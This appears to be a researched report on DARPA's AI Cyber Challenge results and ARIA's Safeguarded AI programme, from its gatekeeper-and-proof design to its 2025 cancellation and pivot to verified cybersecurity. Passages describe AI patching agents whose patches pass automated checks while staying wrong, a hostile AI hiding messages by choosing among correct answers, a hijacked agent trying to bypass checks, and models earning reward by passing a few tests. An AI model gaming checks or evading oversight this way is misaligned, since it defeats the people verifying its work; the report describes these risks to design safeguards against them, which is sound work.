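| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 91% | $103,300 |
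| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 95% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 43% | $7,800 |

DARPA gave an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because Carney's slides show that a "task" meant any successful proof, patch, assessment or bundle, and DARPA's average probably includes many duplicates. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 per task implies about 2,400 successes, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions excluding duplicates, and some of those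 were wrong. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

The cost per scoring patch, a more informative measure, was about $3,300 for Team Atlanta and $1,600 for Theori, including the cost of finding the flaws. That is still cheap for skilled security work, but it excludes the cost of two years of development.

### Planted flaws and real ones

The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities, so that language models could not simply recall the answers. This also let the organisers choose how hard the flaws would be. Zhang and colleagues later ran ordinary fuzzing in a laboratory, without a language model, and found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow more complicated rules.

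The organisers deliberately made some flaws easy to find so that they could test patching and the removal of duplicates. A few were artificial back doors, labelled with a "flag" in the code, and a system only had to delete them.

The language models added to what fuzzing could find. The finalists found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing had missed, including some that could be triggered only by a compressed file or by text matching a complex pattern. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that showed the system which code change to examine, so the result is stronger evidence that these systems can review new code than that they can search a large project.

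Carney described the vulnerabilities as "realistic or real". Zhang and colleagues argue that the competition tested whether systems could cope with many different projects rather than with exceptionally difficult flaws. That is useful to test, but the 86% does not predict what share of natural flaws a system would find. Nobody knows how many natural flaws the projects contained, so the share found cannot be calculated.

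Finding real flaws is in some ways more impressive than finding planted ones. DARPA reported six real flaws in C and 12 in Java, though the maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel. CyberScoop noted that all 11 patches were for Java flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities, 12 of them patched.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how often automated checks accept a bad patch. They gave crashes from the final to two AI patching agents and had experts review the patches that passed. The experts found that 20 of the 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, were wrong (38%), as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent taken from Atlantis (46%).

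Some patches stopped an endless loop by limiting repetitions without correcting the mistake that caused it. One prevented a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another changed the links inside an archive when it should only have checked that they were safe. A developer might accept any of these, because the program no longer crashes and its tests still pass.

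The best finalists had lower error rates. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 16% to 21% of the patches from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits were wrong. All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were correct, perhaps because it fuzzed the repaired software for five minutes before submitting. However, it also submitted far fewer patches than most of its rivals.

DARPA had anticipated part of the problem in its rules, which banned "Superman defenses", such as fixing a memory error by removing every instruction that frees memory, and allowed for human review after the round. But Zhang and colleagues list checking whether patches preserve a program's intended behaviour as work for future competitions. The figure of 43 is best read as the number of planted flaws for which a patch met DARPA's conditions. A project's maintainers might not consider those conditions sufficient.

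### Why Team Atlanta won

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of Team Atlanta's large lead to reliability rather than better technology. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, then almost stopped scoring, probably because a challenge based on Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug scored nearly as well as the winners at finding flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a submission bug.

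Theori lost about 16 points to accuracy penalties and finished less than 9 points behind Trail of Bits, so it would have come second without the penalties.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. The estimate is credible partly because many of them belonged to the winning team and had little reason to play down its technology. They could not measure how much each technique contributed, because the organisers had collected data mainly to monitor and score the systems, not to explain their failures.

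Team Atlanta largely agrees in its retrospective. The team built several independent systems so that one failure would not stop the rest, but it still nearly failed. Hours before the deadline, it discovered that Atlantis would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule meant to protect the harnesses. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of whole projects during testing, so the rule could have blocked every patch to those projects.

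Trail of Bits (2025) emphasised its efficiency, having spent $181 per point. The winners spent $263, but Theori spent only $151. A different scoring rule could easily have changed the ranking, and a small project with little money might reasonably prefer the cheaper systems.

### Adoption by maintainers

By the time the finalists released their systems, bug reports produced with AI had become a new burden on maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, ended their bug bounty because AI-written reports were overwhelming them. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for reporting genuine flaws without supplying patches. DARPA's emphasis on proofs and patches addresses both complaints, provided the patches are good.

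DARPA and ARPA-H offered the finalists another $1.4 million to put their technology to use. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), teams had to show that they had deployed it in critical infrastructure projects to get the money.

Adoption was slow. More than six months after the final, Chin and colleagues found the seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams", mainly because the teams had built them for the competition's cloud, which had since shut down. The researchers, most of whom were at Georgia Tech, adapted Atlantis to run on local machines and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. This confirmed that the technology works outside the competition, but the researchers were still running it themselves.

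### General-purpose models in 2026

General-purpose AI soon matched much of what the finalists had built. In February 2026, members of Team Atlanta had ten combinations of coding agents and models try to patch the 63 planted flaws without special instructions, then reviewed the patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45, compared with 33 for Claude Code with a 2025 model, according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026).

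A single off-the-shelf agent could therefore patch about as many of these flaws as all seven finalists combined. The agents had an easier job, since they received a crashing input for every flaw and did not have to manage dozens of challenges at once. But the reviewers also examined the patches that passed the automated checks and rejected those that were still wrong, about 20% even for the best combinations. Having another AI agent choose among three candidate patches helped.

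Specialised systems also improved. *Prism* (2026), which coordinates several teams of language-model agents, reportedly fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the competition. It fixed 13 of 21 cases in which the crash record did not point to the code that needed changing.

AI also became much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cybersecurity tests. This counts against treating Mythos as unique, but it also means that more than one company had reached this level. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to make cyber reasoning systems simpler, but think conventional tools will remain useful because language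 models still give fabricated and inconsistent answers.

High scores on known vulnerabilities can also be misleading. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a September 2026 benchmark of the same name. In that benchmark, checking only whether the original crash had stopped inflated agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83. About one fix in four was a memorised patch. An agent that remembers the official fix for an old flaw may do worse on new flaws, where maintainers most need help.

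## Safeguarded AI: the original plan

In the AI Cyber Challenge, some bad patches passed the automated checks because nobody had specified exactly what the repaired programs should do. The original plan for Safeguarded AI also relied on conventional software to check an AI's work, but it required an exact specification and dealt with physical systems such as power grids. A powerful AI that nobody had to trust would produce a controller and a proof that the controller was safe, and a small, trusted program would check the proof.

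David Dalrymple, the Programme Director, published the programme thesis in February 2024 and later revised it in response to public feedback. ARIA changed much of the plan from autumn 2025 onward.

Dalrymple's thesis begins with the weaknesses of two common safety tests. In an evaluation, testers ask a model a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst answers they can. As with the attacks on HACMS's vehicles, finding no failures is weak evidence about anything the testers didn't try. Users can also build software that calls a model repeatedly, which creates far more situations than testers can cover.

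### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple's alternative was a "gatekeeper", a set of AI tools and checks that stands between a powerful AI and the world. It would work as follows:

1. **Model the environment.** Experts in the field, such as grid engineers, write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, with AI assistants drafting parts of it. The model defines the states the system can be in and how one state leads to another. People must be able to read and audit it, because every later step relies on it.
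2. **Specify safety.** The experts define harm in terms of the model, for example as an overloaded power line, and set a limit on its probability. They can also compare the AI with doing nothing, by limiting the chance that it harms someone who would otherwise have been unharmed.
3. **Train a controller.** Developers adapt a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models available, into a neural network that does one job well and is easy to verify. If verification turns up a case in which the network fails, they can add that case to the training data.
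4. **Search for a proof.** Another adapted copy of the frontier model looks for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes it out as a certificate.
5. **Check the proof.** A program simple enough for people to verify formally goes through the certificate. A controller without a valid certificate stays out of use. If the certificate is valid, people make the final decision to deploy.

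The plan relies on checking an answer, which can be much easier than finding it. For example, it is very hard to work out which two large primes were multiplied to get a 600-digit number, but anyone with a computer can confirm the right pair in an instant. The AI that searches for the proof can therefore be unreliable, or even hostile, because the checker should reject a false proof. People still have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, and the check would not catch a mistake in the model or the specification.

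A hostile AI might also choose among several correct solutions to send a hidden message or serve some purpose of its own. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals therefore describes a "securely boxed" AI that has to prove its solution is both correct and unique, so it can only give the one right answer or none.

Dalrymple was not sure that full proofs would be feasible. The revised thesis also allows weaker evidence, such as an estimate of the probability of harm that provably converges to the true value as computing power increases. Both kinds of evidence count as "quantitative safety guarantees" in the thesis, but an estimate made with limited computing power can still be wrong.

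### The form of the guarantee

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers a whole family of conditions, including infinitely many that nobody has tested. If *I* is the family and *C* is any set of conditions in it, the guarantee is:

for every *C* in *I*: P(unsafe trajectory, starting from *C*) ≤ *p*

A trajectory is everything that happens to the system over a stated period, and *p* is the highest acceptable probability of harm.

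Suppose an AI controls the batteries and power stations of a regional grid. With made-up numbers, the terms might be:

- **The family *I*** contains every starting demand from 2 to 4 gigawatts and every level of wind power from 0 to 1 gigawatt, with all power lines working or any one of them out.
- **A trajectory** is the state of the grid over the next hour.
- **An unsafe trajectory** is one in which any line carries more than its limit for over a minute.
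- **The bound *p*** is one in a million.

The words "for every" make this guarantee much stricter than a limit on the average failure rate. Suppose the controller works perfectly except when the wind is very low and one particular line is out, which happens in one hour out of 100,000. In those hours it overloads a line 1% of the time. Its average failure rate is one in 10 million, a tenth of the limit. It still fails the guarantee, because its failure rate in that one situation is 10,000 times the limit.

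Engineers who relied on testing instead would need about three million failure-free hours, or roughly 340 years, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million per hour under a single set of conditions. A simulator could run those hours quickly, but only for the conditions that somebody chose to simulate.

The guarantee has limits even if the proof is perfect. It does not apply when two lines fail together, since the family covers only one failure at a time, and it lasts only an hour. If the operators renew it every hour for a year, the total risk could be as high as 8,760 in a million, or about 0.9%. They would have to decide whether that is low enough, and the thesis does not propose a value of *p* for any application.

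### Three technical areas, three sceptical claims

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to refute an argument that the approach would fail. This section uses the original numbering.

| Area | Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can write models and specifications, plus a language and checker for proofs |
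| TA2, Machine Learning | Even with a specification, training an AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive | A controller for an important complex system, tested in simulation, that has a verified safety bound and outperforms uncertified ones |
| TA3, Applications | Even if such AI existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that uses and maintains a real deployment |

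TA1 had four parts: theory, the software that implements it, the interface, and ways for affected people to agree on specifications and acceptable risks. Engineers in different fields describe their systems with different mathematics, and the theory was meant to provide a single language for them. Dalrymple listed nearly 20 kinds of model that this language should be able to express. Models from different fields also had to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model could change the demand for electricity in a grid model.

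TA2's researchers would train AI to help write the models, reason about them, verify safety and produce controllers. Dalrymple thought that a reliable method for making AI meet any specification would also help people with harmful aims, so TA2 would work in secret and strictly protect its models and algorithms. TA1 would publish its work as open-source software by default, and TA3's teams could own what they built.

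### The goal for the end of 2027

Dalrymple aimed to end the programme with a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, where AI would improve on existing operations in both performance and robustness. The estimated value of full deployment in that domain had to be in the billions of pounds. Suggested domains included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

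The selection criteria favoured problems that scientists already understand and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. A suitable problem had to come in sizes ranging from almost trivial to beyond current methods, and operators had to have an existing way of handling it, so that researchers could measure any improvement. Chaotic systems, in which tiny initial differences lead to very different outcomes, were poor candidates.

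Dalrymple also had a much larger aim, a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees is a workable route to powerful and safe AI. The thesis uses a simple game to explain why this might matter. Two rivals each decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees. Holding back in this way costs them money for as long as the research takes. Dalrymple guessed that people expected the research to take 30 years and guaranteed AI to earn only 3% of what unrestricted AI would earn in the meantime. With those expectations, neither rival wants an agreement. If they instead expected the research to take 13 years and guaranteed AI to earn 6%, each would be willing to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same.

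The result depends heavily on these figures, which are assumptions rather than measurements. A successful grid controller would also be weak evidence about the next 13 years of research. It could show that the approach works for one well-understood system, but a consensus about all powerful AI would require much more evidence.

### Funding stages and gates

Dalrymple planned to fund the theory first, and to let its researchers change problems every quarter or even every month. The first application projects would come next, with small sums to find out what users needed, collect data and write early models by hand. Dalrymple had originally put the applications last, but moved them up because reviewers worried that the tools might not suit any real problem.

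The largest staged award was for machine learning. In April 2025, ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. It then planned to give one organisation £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027, though it reserved the right to make no award. Teams without first-stage funding could also compete for the £18 million. Together, the two stages would use almost a third of the programme's £59 million.

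ARIA cared as much about the organisation as about its research. For-profit companies and universities could not hold the main award directly, though they could set up a separate non-profit to do so. The winner had to be based in Britain and have excellent cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to serve humanity and society at large. ARIA's June 2025 call gave applicants up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about governance, security, money and staff. These requirements fit Dalrymple's concern about misuse, but they also meant that ARIA was looking for a first-rate AI laboratory with the governance of a public trust, an unusual combination that in many cases would not yet exist.

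Both calls gave the same deadlines for the rest of the programme:

| Due | Milestone |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the initial requirements for TA1's software and interface |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to two to four areas |
| September 2026 | The theory teams hand over a full specification of the language |
| August–September 2027 | The software teams finish and give their code to the machine-learning organisation to maintain |
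| End of 2027 | The application teams deliver products or real pilot deployments |

The schedule was tight. ARIA would choose the final applications two months before the theorists finished specifying the language. The application teams could start early with prototypes, but they would have the finished software for only about four months before their deadline. The plan also depended heavily on the machine-learning organisation, which had to approve the requirements, supply the AI tools and take over the code.

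### Numerical criteria and judgement

ARIA specified the funding, the dates and the number of teams exactly. For example, applicants for the £18 million needed at least £3.6 million in conditional commitments from other funders. The technical goals were much less precise. Dalrymple required better performance and robustness than existing operations but did not say how much better, so in principle a tiny improvement would have been enough.

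For machine learning, ARIA asked applicants to propose measures for each of the four objectives and to record how well off-the-shelf tools already did. Applicants also had to predict how the scores would change over two years, taking general progress in AI into account. This was sensible, since a team could otherwise take credit for gains from somebody else's new model. The application teams would build the benchmarks for judging whether the machine-learning work had succeeded.

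Other areas relied on judgement. ARIA would assess the theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. Users elsewhere in the programme would review the interface. The software had to meet requirements that its developers would first work out with the theorists. So, unlike GARD's targets, most of the programme's technical standards did not exist when the work began. This is reasonable for early research, and DARPA had also let XAI's teams propose their own measures.

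### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple's plan belongs to a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. These methods combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, and critics doubted all three parts.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but this showed only that the software would do what its design required, not that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

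Dickson's hardest example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person could require simulating the whole body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann mainly argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees may still be right. Engineers can then prove that the system is safe in every case the model allows. Formal-methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

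Ammann suggested checking whether any of a virus's proteins could interact with proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. This check would be far easier than simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It answers only part of the objection, because Dickson had pointed out that DNA can cause harm in other ways, such as when someone inserts it directly into a cell's genome.

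Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had misdescribed the approach, which aims to quantify the risk and does not require a failure rate of zero. This is a fair defence of Dalrymple's thesis, whose guarantee explicitly allows a probability *p*. Dickson was also responding to a stronger proposal, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, for AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons.

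The harder problem is deciding whether an approximation is sound. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing tool and is not opposed to formal methods in general. A world model can easily leave out details such as the shadows that caused errors in Boeing's taxiing network.

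Engineers can reduce this risk by making the model more cautious, but only up to a point. A grid model that allows demand to double at any moment will probably cover everything that happens, but there may be no controller that can pass verification against it. Ammann also proposed checking the model against live data, with a runtime monitor and a backup controller like those in Assured Autonomy. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea but thought it would be pointless for anyone who truly believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since a proof about a model doesn't show that the model still applies, which is what the monitor checks. But the objection does show that the method alone can't provide everything the word "guarantee" implies.

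Both sides agreed that the approach suits some domains better than others. Ammann recommended it for electrical grids and supply chains but advised against using it to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cited narrow, well-understood domains to argue that the approach was feasible, but cited the dangers of AI in general to argue that it was important. Ammann answered that safer infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do, and that the same workflow could produce many narrow applications. The first claim is plausible for software and grids, but there was no evidence for the second until somebody had built at least one such application.

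### Who writes the specification?

A controller can meet its specification and still do something people object to. Dalrymple saw a "substantial risk" that specifications would not reflect the views of everyone affected, and planned to fund two to four social science teams to develop ways of choosing specifications collectively.

Ammann argued that writing a specification is easier than writing down human values. A specification only has to state which conditions a particular system must avoid. People can also read and dispute it, whereas it is hard to tell how a written set of principles affects an ordinary language model's behaviour. AI can help by producing surprising cases that the specification allows.

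This works well when engineers already agree on the limits, as they do for the current in a power line, but less well for questions like whose electricity the controller should cut first in a shortage. Some harms may have no usable definition. Dickson's example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

### Do the proofs scale?

Hatfield-Dodds called the weights of large models "completely intractable to reason about", because even a small language model has billions of them. Verification tools also often treat a computer's rounded arithmetic as exact, which can make their conclusions irrelevant.

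Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the proof would concern the system's effects in the world model, and that nobody was proposing to verify the frontier model itself. This removes the worst of the problem, but Dalrymple's plan still required proofs about a neural network adapted for a single task. The proofs about aircraft networks had covered only eight numerical inputs or tiny images, and a national grid has vastly more quantities to track.

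There were several ideas for closing the gap. Engineers could verify the controller for a short period and renew the guarantee before it ran out. If they had a reliable backup, they could limit the proof to showing that the backup could recover the system after the next two steps. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a tool that turned what a neural network had learned about adding numbers into ordinary code, which researchers then proved correct for all numbers. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition also has an exact definition, so the example avoids the problem of writing a specification.

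The greatest hope was that AI would do most of the work. Ammann noted that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems with computer-checked proofs, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proofs but doubted that it would help with models and specifications before it was too late to matter. AI has since become far better at mathematical proof, which strengthens Ammann's case about finding proofs. It does not settle the disagreement about modelling, where a computer cannot check the answer by logic alone. Ammann, too, wanted people to stay in charge of the models, in case a mistaken or hostile AI introduced an error.

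Dickson also pointed out that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggested cryptographic signatures that tie a proof to a particular system, but accepted that the buyer would still have to trust the hardware.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the main proposals were less than two years old and ARIA was already paying for projects that would test them.

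## Safeguarded AI: cancellation and redirection from 2025

In autumn 2025, ARIA stopped the competition to choose the non-profit laboratory at the centre of its original plan for Safeguarded AI. By the following summer the programme had a different director, a new thesis and a new main subject, cybersecurity.

### From the stopped award to the new projects

Applications for the £18 million award were due on 1 October 2025, and ARIA had planned to notify applicants on 17 November. Dalrymple described the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the selection would probably end without a winner. The technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible but quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision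 on a call.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | ARIA invites proposals for the £18 million machine-learning award |
| Around 1 October 2025 | ARIA stops the selection |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA publishes Dalrymple's explanation |
| Early 2026 | ARIA drops the second phase of work on physical systems |
| By 30 April 2026 | Ammann replaces Dalrymple, who becomes a technical adviser |
| May 2026 | ARIA publishes the new thesis and invites cybersecurity proposals |
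| 1 September 2026 | Planned start of the first cybersecurity projects |
| By November 2026 | ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |

ARIA had not yet signed a contract for the £18 million, so cancelling cost it little. Much of the burden fell on the applicants, who had to write long proposals and line up other funders. ARIA helped only those who had won first-stage funding. No applicant appears to have published an account of the cancellation, so the only detailed one is ARIA's.

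Dalrymple blamed the poor prospects on the falling value of the work, not on the applicants. But ARIA's strict conditions on applicants could also have prevented anyone from winning.

The second cancellation affected work on power grids, supply chains and other systems in which software controls physical equipment or operations. ARIA let the existing first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few, but it cancelled the second phase, which was meant to produce working products or pilot deployments.

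ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change of director as normal for an agency whose directors typically serve three years, with a possible two-year extension. Dalrymple had served almost three years. The handover does not explain the change of plan, because Dalrymple had made the first cancellation before it and Ammann had helped run the programme from the beginning.

### ARIA's reasons

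ARIA's main reason was that it no longer expected to need the laboratory. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on long software tasks, had also exceeded expectations. Many of the capabilities ARIA was about to pay for would therefore arrive "soon by default" in other companies' models.

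The evidence for this is good for code and proofs. Ammann's May 2026 call for proposals cites a 2025 benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write programs that provably met 12,504 formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing verified programs. In the thesis, Ammann adds that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. AI's later progress in mathematical proof also supports Dalrymple's forecast.

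The evidence is weaker for the rest of the laboratory's work. The benchmark supplied the specifications, whereas the laboratory would have helped experts write them and build models of physical systems. It would also have trained controllers that could pass verification. The baselines and forecasts ARIA requested from applicants would have tested Dalrymple's reasoning directly, but ARIA does not appear to have published any. The decision was a reasonable bet on a trend, but it was made without public measurements of these tasks.

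ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the physical applications. According to its programme page, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can do harm as well as good. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help both attackers and defenders. Under the original plan, developers could have restricted access to such a model and released only the narrow, certified products it made. The application projects were meant to show that this was safer than offering AI as a general-purpose chat service. There is much less reason to demonstrate this if anyone can use an equally powerful model directly.

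"Falsifying" is a strong word for ARIA's evidence. In its May 2026 call, ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These examples show that models had acquired dangerous skills, but not that developers would always release such models to everyone. The better argument is that several companies had reached a similar level of capability by 2026, so one company's restraint would achieve less.

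Ammann adds in her thesis that "timely international consensus" on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would focus instead on making society more resilient. She cites no evidence about governments or negotiations, and the interview she refers readers to is about AI capabilities.

Faster progress could make agreement easier or harder. In the game Dalrymple used in 2024, rivals agree to hold back only if they expect guaranteed AI to arrive soon enough and to earn enough compared with unrestricted AI. AI that is good at proofs could help by shortening the wait, but more capable unrestricted AI makes agreement harder because rivals give up more for each year they wait. Ammann may be right about the overall effect, but ARIA's decision also worked against consensus, because it cancelled the demonstrations meant to help create it.

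### How other agencies change course

The freedom to do this is central to the research funding model that ARIA copied from DARPA. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes the model's key elements as a flexible organisation and directors with the authority to design programmes, choose projects and actively manage them.

The best evidence on how managers use this authority comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's counterpart to DARPA. Its staff can abandon a project or change its budget or timeline. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. They found that staff changed projects often, most commonly their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance.

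Projects that staff had cut back were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than uncut projects of similar final size. This could mean that staff correctly identified weak projects, or that cuts disrupt research. Goldstein and Kearney favour the first explanation and conclude that active management can make public research more productive if the agency also takes large risks at the start.

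ARIA's decision only partly fits this pattern. ARPA-E's managers mostly responded to the performance of projects they had already funded, while ARIA cancelled an award because of progress elsewhere, before there was any performance to judge. It then moved the £18 million to the programme's tooling work without publishing evidence that this work was going especially well. The research supports giving managers the power to change course, but provides little evidence on whether they can predict what AI companies will do next.

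### The 2024 and 2026 goals

Ammann also renumbered the technical areas. TA1 is now Tooling, and TA2, previously Machine Learning, is now Applications. The end date has not changed.

| Goal in the original plan | Status in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A single language for describing many kinds of system | Widened | Ammann gives more attention to software, computer hardware and scientific models |
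| Open-source software for storing models and checking proofs | Widened | It must serve large numbers of AI agents working at once |
| An interface for experts | Widened | People will also use it to supervise research done by AI |
| Collective ways of choosing specifications | Kept | Researchers will also study how institutions can trust and govern the results |
| A secure non-profit laboratory | Dropped | Teams will use existing frontier models |
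| AI that improves a physical system such as a grid, with a guarantee | Postponed | Cybersecurity comes first, and Ammann may invite more applications in 2027 |
| Consensus on gatekeepers as a route to safe AI | Dropped | Successful examples should change what experts think is achievable |

The required economic value also looks lower. Dalrymple wanted an application worth billions of pounds when fully deployed, while Ammann asks for hundreds of millions a year. The two figures may not be directly comparable, since only the second is explicitly annual.

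The wider tooling goals are very ambitious. Ammann compares the modelling language to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Existing proof software was designed for people, who write text files and check them one at a time. The new software would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects in a shared database. Each AI agent would work on its own copy, and the database could reject changes that lack a valid proof.

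Ammann expects some certificates to be compact mathematical objects rather than step-by-step proofs. A classic example is a Lyapunov function, which is similar to a measure of energy. Suppose a controller halves a system's error, *x*, at every step:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ / 2

The function V(*x*) = *x*² can serve as the certificate. V is zero only when there is no error, and each step reduces it to a quarter of its previous value, so the error must shrink towards zero from any starting point, and nobody has to simulate them all. Finding a suitable V for a power grid is far harder, so researchers train neural networks to act as V and then check the result with a small trusted program. One of ARIA's theory projects, at the University of Birmingham, is studying supermartingale certificates, a version for systems with randomness in which V falls on average.

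The move to cybersecurity avoids much of the dispute about whether anyone can model the physical world well enough. Ammann's call covers "pure cyber", meaning attacks made by sending data to a running program. A program's possible responses are much easier to define than a power grid's response to a storm, so success in cybersecurity would not show that the approach works for grids.

Part of the modelling problem remains. According to the call, manufacturers usually describe a processor's behaviour in documents that are hundreds of pages long and contain ambiguities. A proof about a program can therefore still depend on a wrong assumption about the chip that runs it.

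The cancelled laboratory was supposed to maintain the programme's software. Ammann now lists the toolkit's future maintenance and governance among the questions she has yet to answer.

The programme's position on misuse has also changed. Dalrymple originally wanted the laboratory to work in secret, but by November 2025 he hoped that AI companies would use the open-source toolkit to train their next models in formal reasoning. Proof checkers are useful for this training because they require a program to be correct in every case, which makes it harder for a model to earn a reward by passing a few tests without solving the problem. ARIA always intended to publish the toolkit, but it has not explained why the earlier concern about misuse no longer applies to the skills that companies could train with it.

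### What the cybersecurity teams have to prove

Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now often use the internet. By May 2026 the idea had expanded into a call for many kinds of security-critical software, with six worked examples.

One of these is a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to computers remotely. A team could start with the part that reads incoming messages and checks logins. It would have to prove that malformed messages cannot corrupt memory and that nobody can open a session without a valid login. The proof would assume that the encryption routines and the core of the operating system are correct. A complete replacement for existing SSH servers would be a later goal.

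In another example, a team would prove that everything an AI agent produces, including its requests to use other software, has to pass through a fixed series of checks. The proof would show that a hijacked agent cannot bypass the checks, but not that the checks can recognise a harmful request, which the call explicitly leaves outside the proof.

ARIA originally offered £20 million for three to six building teams (Blue Teams) and one Red Team to attack their work. It then funded eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for further Blue Teams, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each. ARIA now reviews proposals every quarter and may fund none of them.

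### The eight-week cycle

ARIA's new review process is much faster than the phase gates in DARPA's programmes, which came 12 to 18 months apart. Each cycle has three stages:

1. **Build and prove (six weeks).** The Blue Team states what its software must do and what an attacker can do, then writes the software and the proof. The Red Team can watch the work throughout and prepare its attacks.
2. **Attack (one week).** The Red Team tries to break the software. It reports everything it tried and supplies the material needed to repeat any successful attack.
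3. **Review (one week).** The Blue Team studies the report, meets ARIA's staff and proposes its next target, which ARIA must approve.

The work is planned to run from 1 September 2026 to the end of November 2027, which leaves room for at most eight cycles, and probably fewer because ARIA allows for breaks. In the call, ARIA expects a typical team of two to four people and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle, so computing could take about half of a £3 million award.

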